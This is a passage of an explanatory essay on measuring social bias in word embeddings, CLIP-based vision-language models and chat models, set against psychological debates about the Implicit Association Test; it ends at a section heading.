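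So when "nurse" lies close to "she", the embedding may reflect who works as a nurse, what people assume about nurses, or both, and the WEAT can't separate these. The attitudes in the table are clearer evidence of human bias, since the association between Black names and unpleasantness doesn't correspond to any demographic fact.

Counting which words appear near each other is also enough to reproduce the occupation result. Valentini and colleagues compared two kinds of embedding with a simple count of how often each occupation word appears near female and male words in Wikipedia. "Nurse", for instance, was about 3.7 times as likely to appear near a female word as near a male one. The count had a correlation of 0.69 with the real share of women in each job, and both kinds of embedding had 0.71. For names, the count did slightly better, at 0.78 against 0.75. Caliskan and colleagues had reported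 that simple counts gave much weaker results in earlier pilot work, but that work was about which words people freely associate with each other, not about gender and jobs.

The Gradient's *What does it really mean for an algorithm to be biased?* uses embeddings to argue that no measurement is biased in itself. An embedding accurately summarizes how people have used words, and it becomes biased only when someone uses it to measure something else. A historian tracking male and female characters in novels needs the gender associations, and removing them would distort the data. A company that ranks applicants by how close the words in their résumés lie to "professional" treats a record of past usage as a measure of ability. This is close to Kelly's view that a bias is a departure from a norm, because the same associations meet the historian's norm but violate the employer's.

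### Tracing an association to its articles

If an association comes from human writing, removing the right texts should remove it. Retraining an embedding once for every article in a newspaper archive would take far too long, so Brunet and colleagues approximated how removing each article would change the WEAT score. They applied this method to the Simple English Wikipedia and to 20 years of the *New York Times*. In the newspaper, science words lay closer to male terms and arts words to female terms, with an effect size of 1.14. To check their predictions, they removed groups of articles and retrained the embeddings. Across both collections, including a second test on instruments and weapons, removing 38 of the 40 groups chosen for their predicted influence changed the score significantly. Removing random groups did so in only 2 of 36 cases, both in the smaller Wikipedia collection.

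Removing 0.07% of the *New York Times* articles was enough to reverse the association. Most of the articles that had strengthened it were about male scientists and engineers, including several obituaries and a list of 60 new members of an academy of sciences, almost all of them men. One article that had weakened it was headlined "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky". Some of the most influential articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, only synonyms, which confirms that indirect links between words matter in practice.

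These results are good evidence that the association comes from human data, which was the fourth of the five tests for a cognitive bias. They also show a weakness in the measure. Many of the influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words on their lists. A rare word's numbers are based on few examples, so a handful of articles can change them a lot, and the WEAT gives every word on a list equal weight. The reversal may therefore reflect the position of a few uncommon words more than the newspaper's attitude to women in science.

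Brunet and colleagues chose the articles for their effect on GloVe, but removing them also weakened the association in a word2vec embedding. Without the 10,000 articles that contributed most to the association, less than 1% of the archive, the effect size fell from 1.35 to 0.11.

### How far to trust the score

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, prove that the WEAT can find an association where the text contains none. The cosine divides the product of two words' lists of numbers by the length of each list, and in GloVe and skip-gram that length depends on how common the word is. Suppose a neutral word's list has length 2 and gives the same product, 4, with the lists for "pleasant" and "unpleasant". If those lists have lengths 4 and 5, the cosines are 0.5 and 0.4, and the neutral word gets an *s* of 0.10 in favour of "pleasant".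 The problem is small for pairs such as "man" and "woman", which occur about equally often, but pleasant and unpleasant words may differ more in frequency.

A tester can also get almost any result by choosing the words. Ethayarajh and colleagues found "door" more male than "curtain" when the attributes were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "man" and "woman". Both scores were 2, the maximum, because with one target word on each side the score is always 2 or -2, however small the difference. "Dog" and "cat" scored 2 on a raw difference of 0.001.

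This demonstration is less damaging than it looks, since it used only two target words. Two words can be divided in only two ways, and the p-values came out as zero because the test counts only divisions with a strictly larger difference. If it counted ties, the p-value would be 0.5. Caliskan and colleagues used between six and 32 target words a side and took their lists from earlier studies of people, so they had little room to pick words that suited them. Significance is harder to establish for a single word, however. Valentini and colleagues tested each occupation separately by shuffling the short lists of male and female terms, and found only two occupations to be significantly gendered. A test based on the underlying counts found that most occupations were.

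Even established word lists can give misleading results in a new setting. In Spanish, *ciencia* (science), *geometría* (geometry), *escultura* (sculpture) and *novela* (novel) are all grammatically feminine. Embeddings place words of the same grammatical gender closer together, so a literal translation of the English test measures grammar as well as stereotypes. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, rebuilt the Spanish lists with words that have both masculine and feminine forms, such as *científico* and *científica*.

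The same text can also yield different associations depending on the method used to make the embedding. In *Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019), GloVe embeddings trained on Wikipedia showed every bias tested, while CBOW and fastText embeddings showed only some. Stinson's argument that an algorithm can contribute bias of its own applies here. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) reports that even with a single method, scores differed considerably across ten trainings in which only the random element changed.

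Ethayarajh and colleagues developed a measure that directly compares an association in a word embedding with the same association in the training text. For most words, skip-gram on average added nothing to the association in the text. For words with a gender stereotype, such as "nurse", and words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen", it made the gender association stronger than it was in the text.

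### Do biased embeddings make biased programs?

Programs that use embeddings can pick up their biases. An early draft of the 2017 article, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), describes a hypothetical program that rates film reviews by adding up how pleasant each word is. If White names lie closer to pleasant words, a review that names an actor called Brad scores higher than the same review with the name Jamal. The published article adds an example from Google Translate. Turkish uses one pronoun, *o*, for both "he" and "she", and Google Translate at the time turned the Turkish for "O is a doctor. O is a nurse" into "He is a doctor. She is a nurse."

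By 2020, researchers often judged their success in removing bias by whether the WEAT score fell, but Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues knew of no study that had checked whether a lower score made applications fairer. The test had gone from being a sign of bias in text to a predictor of bias in programs, which they call "a somewhat muddy logical journey". So they increased or reduced the bias in embeddings, trained programs on them, and checked whether the programs' behaviour changed to match.

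One of their tasks was working out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", a program that associates farmers with men may link "she" to the nurse. The bias score was the gap in performance between sentences that fit a stereotype and sentences that break it. Another task was detecting hate speech, where the score was the gap in performance between tweets aimed at men and tweets aimed at women. They changed the embeddings either by removing some sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper" before training, or by moving particular words closer together or further apart afterwards.

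The WEAT score and the pronoun program's bias were moderately correlated when the embedding came from word2vec. They were not correlated when it came from fastText, which builds each word's numbers partly from fragments of its spelling. For hate speech detection in English and Spanish, most conditions showed no correlation, and some showed a negative one. The two kinds of embedding led to opposite biases even before anyone altered them. Trained on the same English tweets, the fastText detector was ten points more precise on hate speech aimed at men than on hate speech aimed at women, while the word2vec detector was four points less precise. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues concluded that the WEAT works well for describing human texts but poorly for judging whether a program is fair.

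Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, object that this comparison was often between two different biases. One WEAT list measures whether an embedding associates maths with men and the arts with women, while results on the pronoun sentences depend on whether it associates doctors with men and secretaries with women. An embedding could easily have one bias without the other. They repeated the experiment with attribute and target words drawn from the application's own test sentences, so that both scores measured the same bias. The correlations were then moderate to high for some measures of the programs' behaviour, but still weak or absent for others.

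The mismatch explains part of the original failure, but the rest of the failure appears to be real. A program trained on an embedding can use some of the embedding's patterns heavily and others hardly at all.

### From words to pictures

The WEAT formulas can be applied to lists of numbers that stand for pictures as well as words. A neural network that processes images turns each picture into such a list, and Steed and Caliskan (2021) put those lists into the same formulas. Their Image Embedding Association Test replaces each set of words with a set of pictures. *A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning* (2022) explains the test with an example from the IAT, in which the experimenter feeds in images of flowers, insects, and pleasant and unpleasant things, and measures which lie closer together. Steed and Caliskan found human-like biases in networks that had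 learned from images without human labels.

The test includes 15 standard comparisons, such as men and women against science and the liberal arts. An image network transforms a picture in many successive layers, and *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (2023) stresses that the experimenter must decide which layer's numbers to use. The word version of the test doesn't require this choice. The most informative layer depends on the model and how its developers trained it, so two laboratories could choose different layers of the same network and get different scores.

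*Measuring Social Biases in Grounded Vision and Language Embeddings* (2020), by Ross and colleagues, extends the WEAT to lists of numbers that represent an image and text together. According to *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024), Ross and colleagues found that pleasant concepts lay closer to light skin and typically White names than to dark skin and Black Americans. They could run only some of their tests on two popular sets of captioned photographs, because those sets had too little racial and gender diversity to supply balanced examples. That lack of diversity is also likely to bias any model that learns from such photographs.

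### CLIP and racial categories

Most later studies examine CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match hundreds of millions of images to their captions and released in 2021. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) describes it as one of the most widely used vision-language models, partly because image generators such as Stable Diffusion contain it. CLIP represents images and text as vectors in the same space, so researchers can measure whether a picture of a face is closer to one description or another.

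Several of these studies concern whom models treat as a typical person. Wolfe and Caliskan found in 2022 that vision-language models associate being American with being white, according to *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling*. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) compares how well a photograph of a face fits the caption "a photo of a person" and a version that names the person's race. People tend to mention a characteristic when it departs from what they assume, so if white is the default, the plain caption should fit white faces comparatively well. The study found this pattern, and also found that the caption naming race was the better fit for photographs of Black and Asian people.

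However, the default is weaker than this summary suggests. In three sets of photographs, the plain caption fitted better for 51%, 54% and 33% of white faces, so in the third set the caption with "white" usually fitted better. The evidence for a default is that, in two of the sets, the plain caption fitted better significantly less often for the other categories tested than for white faces.

*Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI* (Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan, 2022) looked at hypodescent, the habit of assigning people of mixed ancestry to whichever of their parents' groups has the lower status. It is a useful case because no fact about a face settles which group the person belongs to, so any consistent answer has to come from a social convention. *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones* (2025) cites the paper alongside a review of many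 studies of hypodescent in people.

An early evaluation, *Evaluating CLIP* (2021), also found racial differences in the labels that CLIP assigns. The model sorted 10,000 photographs of faces into categories. Fourteen of the labels combined a race with a gender, three were related to crime and four were non-human. The share of faces placed in the crime-related categories ranged from 1.3% for one racial group to 24.9% for another. The photographs contained no evidence of crime, so every such label was an error. But CLIP always returns the best match among the labels it is given, so it could assign crime-related labels only because the experimenters had supplied them. *Evaluating CLIP* calls the choice of labels "class design" and warns that it can create or amplify bias, since any developer can invent categories for the model to use.

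### Snap judgements of faces

People judge a stranger's character from the face almost at once, and they often agree about who looks trustworthy, even though a photograph can't show who is. A model that reproduces these impressions can't have learned them from facts about the people pictured. Impressions of faces are therefore a better test of human-like bias than associations between gender and occupation, where the stereotypes match the statistics.

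Wolfe and colleagues (2024) compared the outputs of 43 CLIP models with human ratings from the One Million Impressions dataset. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) summarises their results as showing that the models had learned the human impressions, including those of traits that nobody can see, such as trustworthiness. The more the human raters agreed about a trait, the more closely the models matched them. One would expect this if the models learned from captions, because an impression that most people share should appear more consistently in what they write about pictures.

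Models trained on more data reproduced the impressions more faithfully, which suggests that even a very large collection of images would not average out people's prejudices. If people share a prejudice, more data helps the model learn it more accurately.

The evidence on scale is mixed. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* describes earlier work in which models trained on more data tended to be less biased, though that work covered few biases, models and datasets. Both findings could be true. More data might weaken a crude association that came from a lopsided sample while sharpening a subtle judgement that most people share. The 2025 study itself found that pretraining data predict how biased a model is, and that this bias correlates with performance on other tasks. If so, choosing data to make a model more capable may not also make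 it fairer.

CLIP is no longer new, and these results don't show how the multimodal chat models of 2026 behave, but later systems reuse parts of CLIP. Stable Diffusion, which used CLIP to process its prompts, inherited the impressions of faces, and Wolfe and colleagues found that these could combine with demographic stereotypes and amplify them. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024) points out that some newer models attach a language model to CLIP's image network and train only the language model. The image network keeps whatever associations it had, which the language model may or may not pass on.

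### Associations that a program contains but doesn't use

A high score on one of these tests shows that an experimenter can recover an association from a model's numbers, but it doesn't show that the model uses it. Suppose the programmer adds first names to the twelve records of people who are good or bad with computers. If most people in the "good" group have men's names, an experimenter can find a link between men and computers in the records. But the program still only subtracts ages and counts votes, so swapping the names wouldn't change its answers.

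To show that a program uses an association, researchers have to change the association and see whether the output changes too. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues did this by altering embeddings, and the output changed reliably in only a few settings. Measuring an association in CLIP comes closer to showing that the model uses it, because CLIP works by comparing images with text. When *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* examines which faces CLIP retrieves for a short caption, it measures both an association and the model's behavior. However, the study used close-up photographs of faces and one kind of short caption, and it notes that results may differ in other uses.

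A chat model processes its input much more than CLIP or a word embedding does. It combines each word with the rest of the conversation through many layers, and post-training may have taught it to reject a stereotype that an embedding test would find. Distances between words can't show whether the stereotype affects the model's answers, so researchers give chat models choices to make instead.

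## Is implicit bias in people itself learned from statistics?

Calling a model's bias "only statistics" assumes that human bias is something more. Psychologists disagree about whether it is, and over the past decade support has grown for the idea that people learn much of their implicit bias by registering which things tend to occur together.

### Hidden attitudes or registered patterns

On the traditional view, as Apsel and Jones summarise it, an implicit test reveals a personal attitude that someone is unwilling or unable to express. Frank says that women and men are equally suited to careers, but his sorting times would show what he really thinks. The rival view explains those times without a hidden opinion. Frank has heard women mentioned alongside families all his life and his memory has registered the pairing, so one idea now quickly brings the other to mind, whether or not he approves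 of the association.

Evidence has weakened the claim that these attitudes are unconscious. In *Implicit Social Cognition*, Greenwald and Lai (2020) describe an experiment in which Hahn and colleagues explained to people how the IAT works, then asked them to predict their results on five tests they hadn't yet taken. The predictions were accurate enough to suggest some conscious access to the associations. The experiment doesn't settle whether the associations are opinions or traces of experience.

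### Neutral words in bad company

The rival view is hard to test with flowers and insects. People knowingly prefer flowers and write more kindly about them, so a match between minds and texts could come from openly held opinions. Hauser and Schwarz (2022), in *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep*, avoided this problem by using words that hardly anyone has feelings about.

On a scale from 1 (unpleasant) to 9 (pleasant), people rate "cause" at 5.1, which is almost neutral, yet the nouns that most often follow it include "death", "problems", "pain" and "cancer". They rate "restore" at 5.9, and it tends to precede words like "order", "confidence" and "health". Linguists call a word's tendency to appear with positive or negative words semantic prosody. Hauser and Schwarz picked four neutral verbs that usually appear with positive words (gain, guarantee, restore, provide) and four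 that usually appear with negative ones (cause, commit, ease, peddle). They added eight control verbs with matching ratings that don't lean as strongly toward positive or negative words.

In the first experiment, 78 students sorted nouns such as "joy" and "greed" as positive or negative, and one of the verbs flashed up for 200 milliseconds before each noun. This method, evaluative priming, works because an unpleasant word speeds up the next negative judgement and slows the next positive one. The students sorted negative nouns 16 milliseconds faster after verbs that usually appear with negative words than after verbs that usually appear with positive words, and they sorted positive nouns 26 milliseconds faster after the second group of verbs than after the first. None of the nouns often appears near any of the verbs, so familiar phrases can't explain the result.

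A second experiment, with 89 students, replaced the nouns with pictures of things like kittens and cockroaches, and added openly emotional verbs such as "hate" and "comfort" for comparison. The table shows how much faster, on average, the students responded when the verb matched the picture.

| Verb shown first | Negative pictures | Positive pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Openly positive or negative | 43 ms | 48 ms |
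| Neutral, one-sided company | 46 ms | 37 ms |
| Neutral, control | 13 ms | -8 ms |

The effect of verbs that appear mostly beside good words or mostly beside bad ones did not differ reliably from that of the emotional verbs, and the controls had no significant effect. Embarrassment can't explain why people rate "cause" as neutral, since they have no social reason to hide a dislike of a verb. "Ease" is especially interesting because it often appears beside "pain", yet easing pain is good. But Hauser and Schwarz report only averages across each set of four verbs, so "ease" may not have had the same effect as the others in its set.

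Four verbs of each kind is a small sample, and the neutral ratings came from different people than the students. The direction of causation is also uncertain. Hauser and Schwarz chose words that already appeared mostly with good or mostly with bad things, and did not change those pairings. They therefore grant that people may use "cause" with bad things because the word already felt slightly bad. Apsel and Jones have since tested the same words on language models.

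The words that usually appear around a word can also influence deliberate judgements. Hauser and Schwarz (2023), in *Semantic prosody*, describe an experiment with an invented medical outcome, "endocrination of abdominal lipid tissue". People thought it was bad if they read that something "caused" it, but not if they read that something "produced" it.

### Predicting people's associations from text

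If people learn associations from language, text should predict how a population scores on an IAT. Bhatia and Walasek (2023), in *Predicting implicit attitudes with natural language data*, tested this on about 200,000 responses to 95 IATs, with pairs ranging from gay and straight people to dogs and cats. They tried to predict the average score on each test from a word2vec embedding trained on news.

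The study's best method used a regression, fitted to 13,915 words that people had rated for pleasantness, to estimate a word's rating from its list of numbers. For each IAT, the researchers estimated ratings for the two concepts, such as "astrology" and "science", and took the difference. These differences explained 26% of the variation in average scores across the tests, compared with 13% for a WEAT-style measure that used the psychologists' original word lists.

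The same text estimates were much worse at predicting what people said about the concepts. Of 11 self-report measures, they best predicted people's opinion of how their culture regards the two concepts, but explained only 13% of the variation in it. People's stated preferences alone explained 24% of the variation in IAT averages, and adding the text estimates raised this to 41%.

Bhatia and Walasek conclude that language uniquely tracks implicit attitudes. Their figures support a weaker claim, because stated preferences alone explained nearly as much of the variation in average IAT scores as text did (24% against 26%). An average IAT score seems to reflect both what people say they like and something else present in their language. Most of the variation remains unexplained. The text-based method also wrongly predicted that people would favour Pepsi over Coke, probably because "coke" is also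 a drug and a fuel. It explained 55% of the variation for tests that used words, but only 12% for tests that used pictures.

Lewis and Lupyan (2020) grouped career-and-family IAT scores from 656,636 people by the main language of each person's country, 25 languages in all. For each language, they trained embeddings and measured how strongly the text linked men with careers and women with families. People's implicit association was stronger where the link in the text was stronger, with a correlation of 0.48 for embeddings from Wikipedia and 0.50 for embeddings from film and television subtitles, which covered 20 of the languages. The associations people reported when asked directly did not correlate reliably with either set of embeddings.

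The sample included only 25 languages, so the plausible range for the Wikipedia figure is wide, from 0.11 to 0.74. Countries that differ in language also differ in many other ways. For example, the median age of a country's population predicted its implicit association better (0.61) than its Wikipedia text did. Lewis and Lupyan therefore ran a pre-registered follow-up comparing British and American participants on 31 other IATs. Associations that were stronger in British than in American text tended to be stronger in British people as well.

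Lewis and Lupyan also looked at features of language that change too slowly to simply reflect current opinion. Speakers of languages with more pairs like "waiter" and "waitress" had stronger implicit associations (a correlation of 0.57), but grammatical gender itself made no reliable difference. The correlation is suggestive, though many of the languages with more of these pairs are European, so their speakers have more in common than vocabulary. They say their data can't show whether language shapes the stereotype or reflects it.

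### Are people biased, or places?

On a more radical version of the rival view, much of the bias lies outside the individual. Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2017), in *The Bias of Crowds*, started from puzzling results on implicit tests. One person's score changes a lot from one occasion to the next, but the average for a city or a state hardly moves. Children score much like adults, although they have had less time to form attitudes. Scores also predict little about individuals but a good deal about regions.

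Payne and colleagues suggest that a person's implicit bias score mostly reflects which ideas come easily to mind at that moment, and that this depends on the person's surroundings. Individual scores fluctuate as people encounter different cues. Averaging removes most of this fluctuation, since the random error in the average of 100 people's scores is a tenth of the error in one person's score, and what remains reflects their shared surroundings. Similarly, if people leaving one film are consistently more frightened than people leaving others, we conclude that the film is scary.

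Their main evidence is a reanalysis of an experiment in which students on 18 university campuses took a test twice. The correlation between a student's two scores was only 0.25, but between a campus's two averages it was 0.72. When the researchers shuffled students randomly among campuses, the correlation between group averages fell to the level of the individual one, so averaging alone doesn't explain the stability. Bias also seems to reflect a place's history. In his slides in the National Academies' *Implicit bias reflects systemic racism*, Payne reports that present-day bias correlates with the proportion of the population enslaved in 1860, at 0.37 across counties and 0.64 across states. Present-day inequalities such as segregation partly account for the link.

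Connor and Evers objected in *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)* (2020) that these results don't require bias to belong to places. If people have fairly stable biases that the test measures badly, and more biased people happen to cluster in some places, averaging scores by place will produce the same results. Connor and Evers also averaged scores by day of the week. Bias was highest on Sundays and lowest on Fridays, and the pattern was extremely stable (0.95), but the weekday explained only about 0.01% of the differences between individual scores. They argued that the reasoning from stability would therefore make implicit bias a property of weekdays too, a conclusion they expected nobody to accept.

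Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2021), in *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model*, reply that the critique restates their own theory, and that even a small weekday effect could matter across a country. They are right that the two sides predict nearly the same data. The campus students were in the same surroundings both times they were tested, so we can't tell from their scores whether the stability came from the students or the campus. Following students who change campuses would be a better test.

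### How much can the IAT bear?

All of this evidence except the priming experiments depends on the IAT or similar implicit tests, and critics doubt that the IAT measures what its name suggests. Greenwald and Lai pooled earlier studies and found a test-retest correlation of 0.50, so people's scores on one occasion account for only a quarter of the variation in their scores on the next. Within a single sitting, the test is much more consistent (0.80). Greenwald and Lai consider it good enough for research on groups but not for diagnosing individuals. Carpenter, Goedderz and Lai (2023), in *Individual Differences in Implicit Bias Can Be Measured Reliably*, suggest giving each person the same test several times.

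IAT scores also correlate weakly with people's stated opinions. In Lewis and Lupyan's data, the correlation between implicit and explicit associations of gender with career was 0.16. Unreliability explains some of that, but probably not all of it, because two tests that measured exactly the same thing, each with a reliability of 0.50, would still correlate at about 0.50. Defenders of the IAT conclude that it measures something different from stated opinion, but a critic can reply that the difference may be an artefact of the sorting task.

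The most heated dispute is over how well implicit measures predict behaviour. Brownstein, Madva and Gawronski report in *Understanding Implicit Bias* that meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have found average correlations of 0.14 to 0.28 between the two, so implicit measures account for about 2% to 8% of the variation in behaviour. In one of those meta-analyses, Oswald and colleagues (2013) concluded that the IAT "provides little insight into who will discriminate against whom".

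Brownstein and colleagues defend measures of implicit bias by comparing them with other measures. Scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, correlate with first-year grades at 0.24, and people's stated beliefs about other groups correlate with their behaviour towards them at only 0.12. A low average correlation can also hide large differences between situations. Someone who likes hot dogs, for example, won't eat one straight after a big meal. In a meta-analysis of 167 priming studies, Cameron and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.40 under the conditions where theories of automatic thought predict a link, such as when people have little chance to deliberate, and about zero where the theories predict none. Because the theories were older than the analysis, this is a good answer to the charge that such conditions are excuses made after the fact. It doesn't justify using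 a single IAT score to judge a particular employee.

In March 2026, *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* reported an adversarial collaboration, a study that researchers with opposing views design together. Its authors include Gregory Mitchell and Philip Tetlock, who had worked on the sceptical 2013 meta-analysis. According to Replication Index's *Willful Incompetence* (2025), the collaboration claims that IAT scores predict behaviour, such as trusting a partner with money, and are distinct from self-reported bias. The blog disputes this, arguing that similar tasks can produce the same pattern because they share quirks. Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025) adds that once statisticians allow for measurement error, one underlying attitude often fits the data as well as separate implicit and explicit ones.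 Brownstein and colleagues, however, cite a study of 24,015 people, using seven implicit and three explicit measures, in which separate attitudes fitted better than one.

Implicit bias scores predict individual behaviour only weakly, but this matters less for the comparison with machines because Caliskan and colleagues, Bhatia and Walasek, and Lewis and Lupyan all compared text with group averages, which are stable. The objection that the scores are artefacts of the test matters more. An artefact of how people press keys shouldn't correlate with newspaper text, but familiarity might, since common words are easier to sort and a word's frequency also affects its embedding. Familiarity could therefore explain some of the agreement between people and text.

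### Associations or beliefs?

Philosophers and psychologists also disagree about whether implicit attitudes are associations or propositions. An association is only a link between concepts, so that "women" brings "family" to mind. A proposition is a claim that can be true or false, such as that women care more about their families than men do. Greenwald and Lai note that many theories of social judgement contrast associations with propositions, and that most of these theories are too broad for experiments to decide between them.

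The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argued in 2016 that implicit attitudes have propositional structure and are a kind of belief. If they were only associations between concepts, they should change only when people encounter new pairings or when old ones slowly fade, and the quality of an argument should make no difference. He cited an experiment in which students read arguments for hiring more Black professors. Strong arguments shifted their IAT scores more than weak ones did, although both kinds mentioned Black professors in a favourable context.

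Alex Madva has argued the opposite, because implicit attitudes are often insensitive to logical form. The beliefs that women are weak and that women are not weak contradict each other, but both put "women" next to "weak". In a 2008 experiment by Gawronski and colleagues, people who practised answering "no" to stereotyped pairings ended up with stronger automatic stereotypes. The verbs in Hauser and Schwarz's experiments also fit this view, since few people would defend the belief that causing is bad. Neil Levy takes a middle position, arguing that implicit attitudes respond to some reasons but not to others, and do so too unevenly to count as beliefs.

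This dispute is about the form of the attitude and leaves its source open. People can also learn beliefs from regularities, as when a child who sees only female nurses concludes that nurses are women. But the form affects what to look for when comparing people with machines. If human implicit bias consists of links, an embedding already contains something broadly similar. If it consists of beliefs, a model would also have to change its answers in response to good arguments but not bad ones.

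### The same source, used differently

People's associations can't all come from shared text. Greenwald and Lai describe a study in which only men linked women with weakness and only women linked men with coldness. The two groups speak the same language, so something about the self must have shaped what each group learned from it. Career stereotypes seem more like something people simply absorb, since 84% of women and 77% of men show them on the IAT, even though they are unfavorable to women. People also learn from what they see and how others treat them, whereas a language model learns mostly from what people chose to write.

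If the statistical view is broadly right, a model trained on human text gets its associations from one of the places where people get theirs, so learning its bias from statistics does not make that bias less like ours. How people and models each use these associations remains an open question. Systems with broadly similar sources can differ in this respect. *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (Cohen and Kincaid, 2026) found IAT-like interference between gender and career in Claude Sonnet 4 but almost none in GPT-5.

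Psychologists haven't settled this question for people either. Greenwald and Lai list three possible explanations for why associations correlate with behaviour. Frank's association of women with family might automatically make him hesitate over a female applicant. It might instead prompt a conscious thought, perhaps that she will want time off, which he then takes into account. Or the same experiences might have given him both the association and the habit of hesitating, with neither causing the other. Similarly, a model's association of "nurse" with "she" could affect its answer directly, shape the reasoning it writes out first, or play no part in causing a biased habit that the model learned from the same text.

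## Do chat models that reject stereotypes still act on them?

Researchers can ask a chat model what it thinks of a group and then check whether its other answers are consistent with that view. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked in eight models for a split like Frank's, between stated equality and biased choices. Two of the models were from OpenAI, two were from Anthropic and four were built on Meta's Llama. All eight had been through post-training, and all are now several generations old.

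### A clean record on direct questions

GPT-4 did well on existing tests of explicit bias. In one test, for example, it read about a Black and a White person who were out of work and had to say which of them didn't work hard enough to keep a job. The text didn't give the answer, and GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" on 98% of items like this. Bai and colleagues report that in a set of 70 yes-or-no decisions about individuals, it answered yes for 89% of White people and 91% of Black people. Its free writing about different groups was similarly positive, and earlier researchers had found that it mostly refused to agree with stereotyped statements.

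The other seven models didn't take these tests. Their explicit lack of bias is therefore an assumption, and only GPT-4's is a measurement.

### Sorting words between two names

For the indirect measure, Bai and colleagues turned the IAT into a prompt, which they call the LLM Word Association Test. One version lists fourteen words in random order, seven about home life (wedding, parents) and seven about work (office, salary). The model must write "Julia" or "Ben" after each word and add nothing else. The score is the share of home words that go to Julia, plus the share of work words that go to Ben, minus 1. If Julia gets three of the seven home words and Ben gets five of the seven work words, the score is:

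$$\frac{3}{7} + \frac{5}{7} - 1 \approx 0.14$$

A model that follows the stereotype for every word scores 1, and one that reverses it every time scores -1. (The article's printed formula divides by the number of words each name receives, which would give 0.16 here, but its worked example divides by the length of each list. The two versions agree whenever each name gets half the words.)

The word lists came from IATs for people and covered 21 stereotypes: nine about race, four about gender and sexuality, three about religion, and five about health, including age and weight. In one run, GPT-4 assigned five of seven humanities subjects to "girl" and five of seven sciences to "boy", for a score of 0.43. In another, it assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black".

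Across all models and stereotypes, the average score with the main set of prompts was 0.24. Race produced the strongest bias, followed by gender, health and religion. The bias was reversed for sexuality, with "gay" getting slightly more of the pleasant words than "straight". Bai and colleagues count 19 of the 21 stereotypes as present, although each of the four prompt versions alone showed only 15 to 17.

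The race scores are hard to interpret. The highest came from tests that used the labels "black" and "white" (0.71) or "dark" and "light" (0.78) without mentioning people. English speakers talk about dark days and black moods without thinking of race, so the models may partly have been sorting by the connotations of colour words. When the tests used names instead, the average fell to about zero (-0.03 for Black names against White ones). This doesn't show that the models had no racial associations, because the Black names included surnames like Johnson, which are weak evidence of race.

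The gender results don't have this problem, but one of them depended heavily on the exact words in the test. GPT-4 scored between 0.76 and 0.92 on gender and career across three wordings of the instruction, but only 0.17 when synonyms replaced the words from the human test.

### Knowing a stereotype and holding it

A model given two names, seven words about family and seven about work can work out how the experimenter expects it to sort the words, even if it has no bias. The prompt forbids comment, so the model can't say that the names are irrelevant, and there is no other obvious way to sort the words. A person who rejects the stereotype might well give the same answers.

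Two of Bai and colleagues' results fit this objection. Larger models had higher scores, from 0.03 for the smallest Llama chat model to 0.41 for Claude 3 Opus. Larger models are also better at spotting the pattern in a puzzle, which could explain this, though the researchers suggest that post-training may have erased information from small models that larger ones kept. When the researchers told GPT-4 to treat people of all groups equally, its average score dropped from 0.40 to 0.24. The instruction can't have removed the model's knowledge of stereotypes, so the score must depend partly on how the prompt presents the task.

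A model may also be able to identify the stereotype in its own answer. *Could you be wrong* (2025) describes giving ChatGPT a word test with the names Sara and John, then asking whether it could be wrong. ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its pairings. This is a single example, and the question is a strong hint. Bai and colleagues had reported that GPT-4 largely failed to detect bias when it moderated its own answers, but their check used categories such as harassment, hate and violence. The check had little chance of catching an answer that gave "wedding" to Julia, because that fits none of these categories.

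In *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, a blog post about an early version of the article, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman argues that the result is unsurprising. Post-training changes a model's responses to prompts like those its developers thought of, and nobody can cover every prompt that might bring out an association. Researchers also have no agreed way to sample prompts, so it isn't hard to find some that show a large effect. And developers want to keep many of the associations. A model should probably link yoga with women more than with men if more women do yoga, and it can't discuss historical stereotypes without having learned them.

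Bai and colleagues accept much of this. They don't want a model that scores zero on everything, because it might be unable to recognise stereotypes. They offer the test as a first sign of where to look for discrimination, and they warn against comparing its scores with those from the IAT, which depends on reaction times. They use "implicit" to mean only that the measurement is indirect, and make no claim about what is conscious or unconscious.

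That reply concedes that the task has no time pressure. This matters because, in psychology, an attitude is implicit if it comes from an automatic process, as Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*. An indirect method doesn't guarantee such a process, since people can deliberate over an indirect task too. The paper concludes that, for language models, the distinction between implicit and explicit is mainly about method. A high word score meets the definition of implicit bias used here, but it isn't evidence of an automatic process.

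### Choosing between two people

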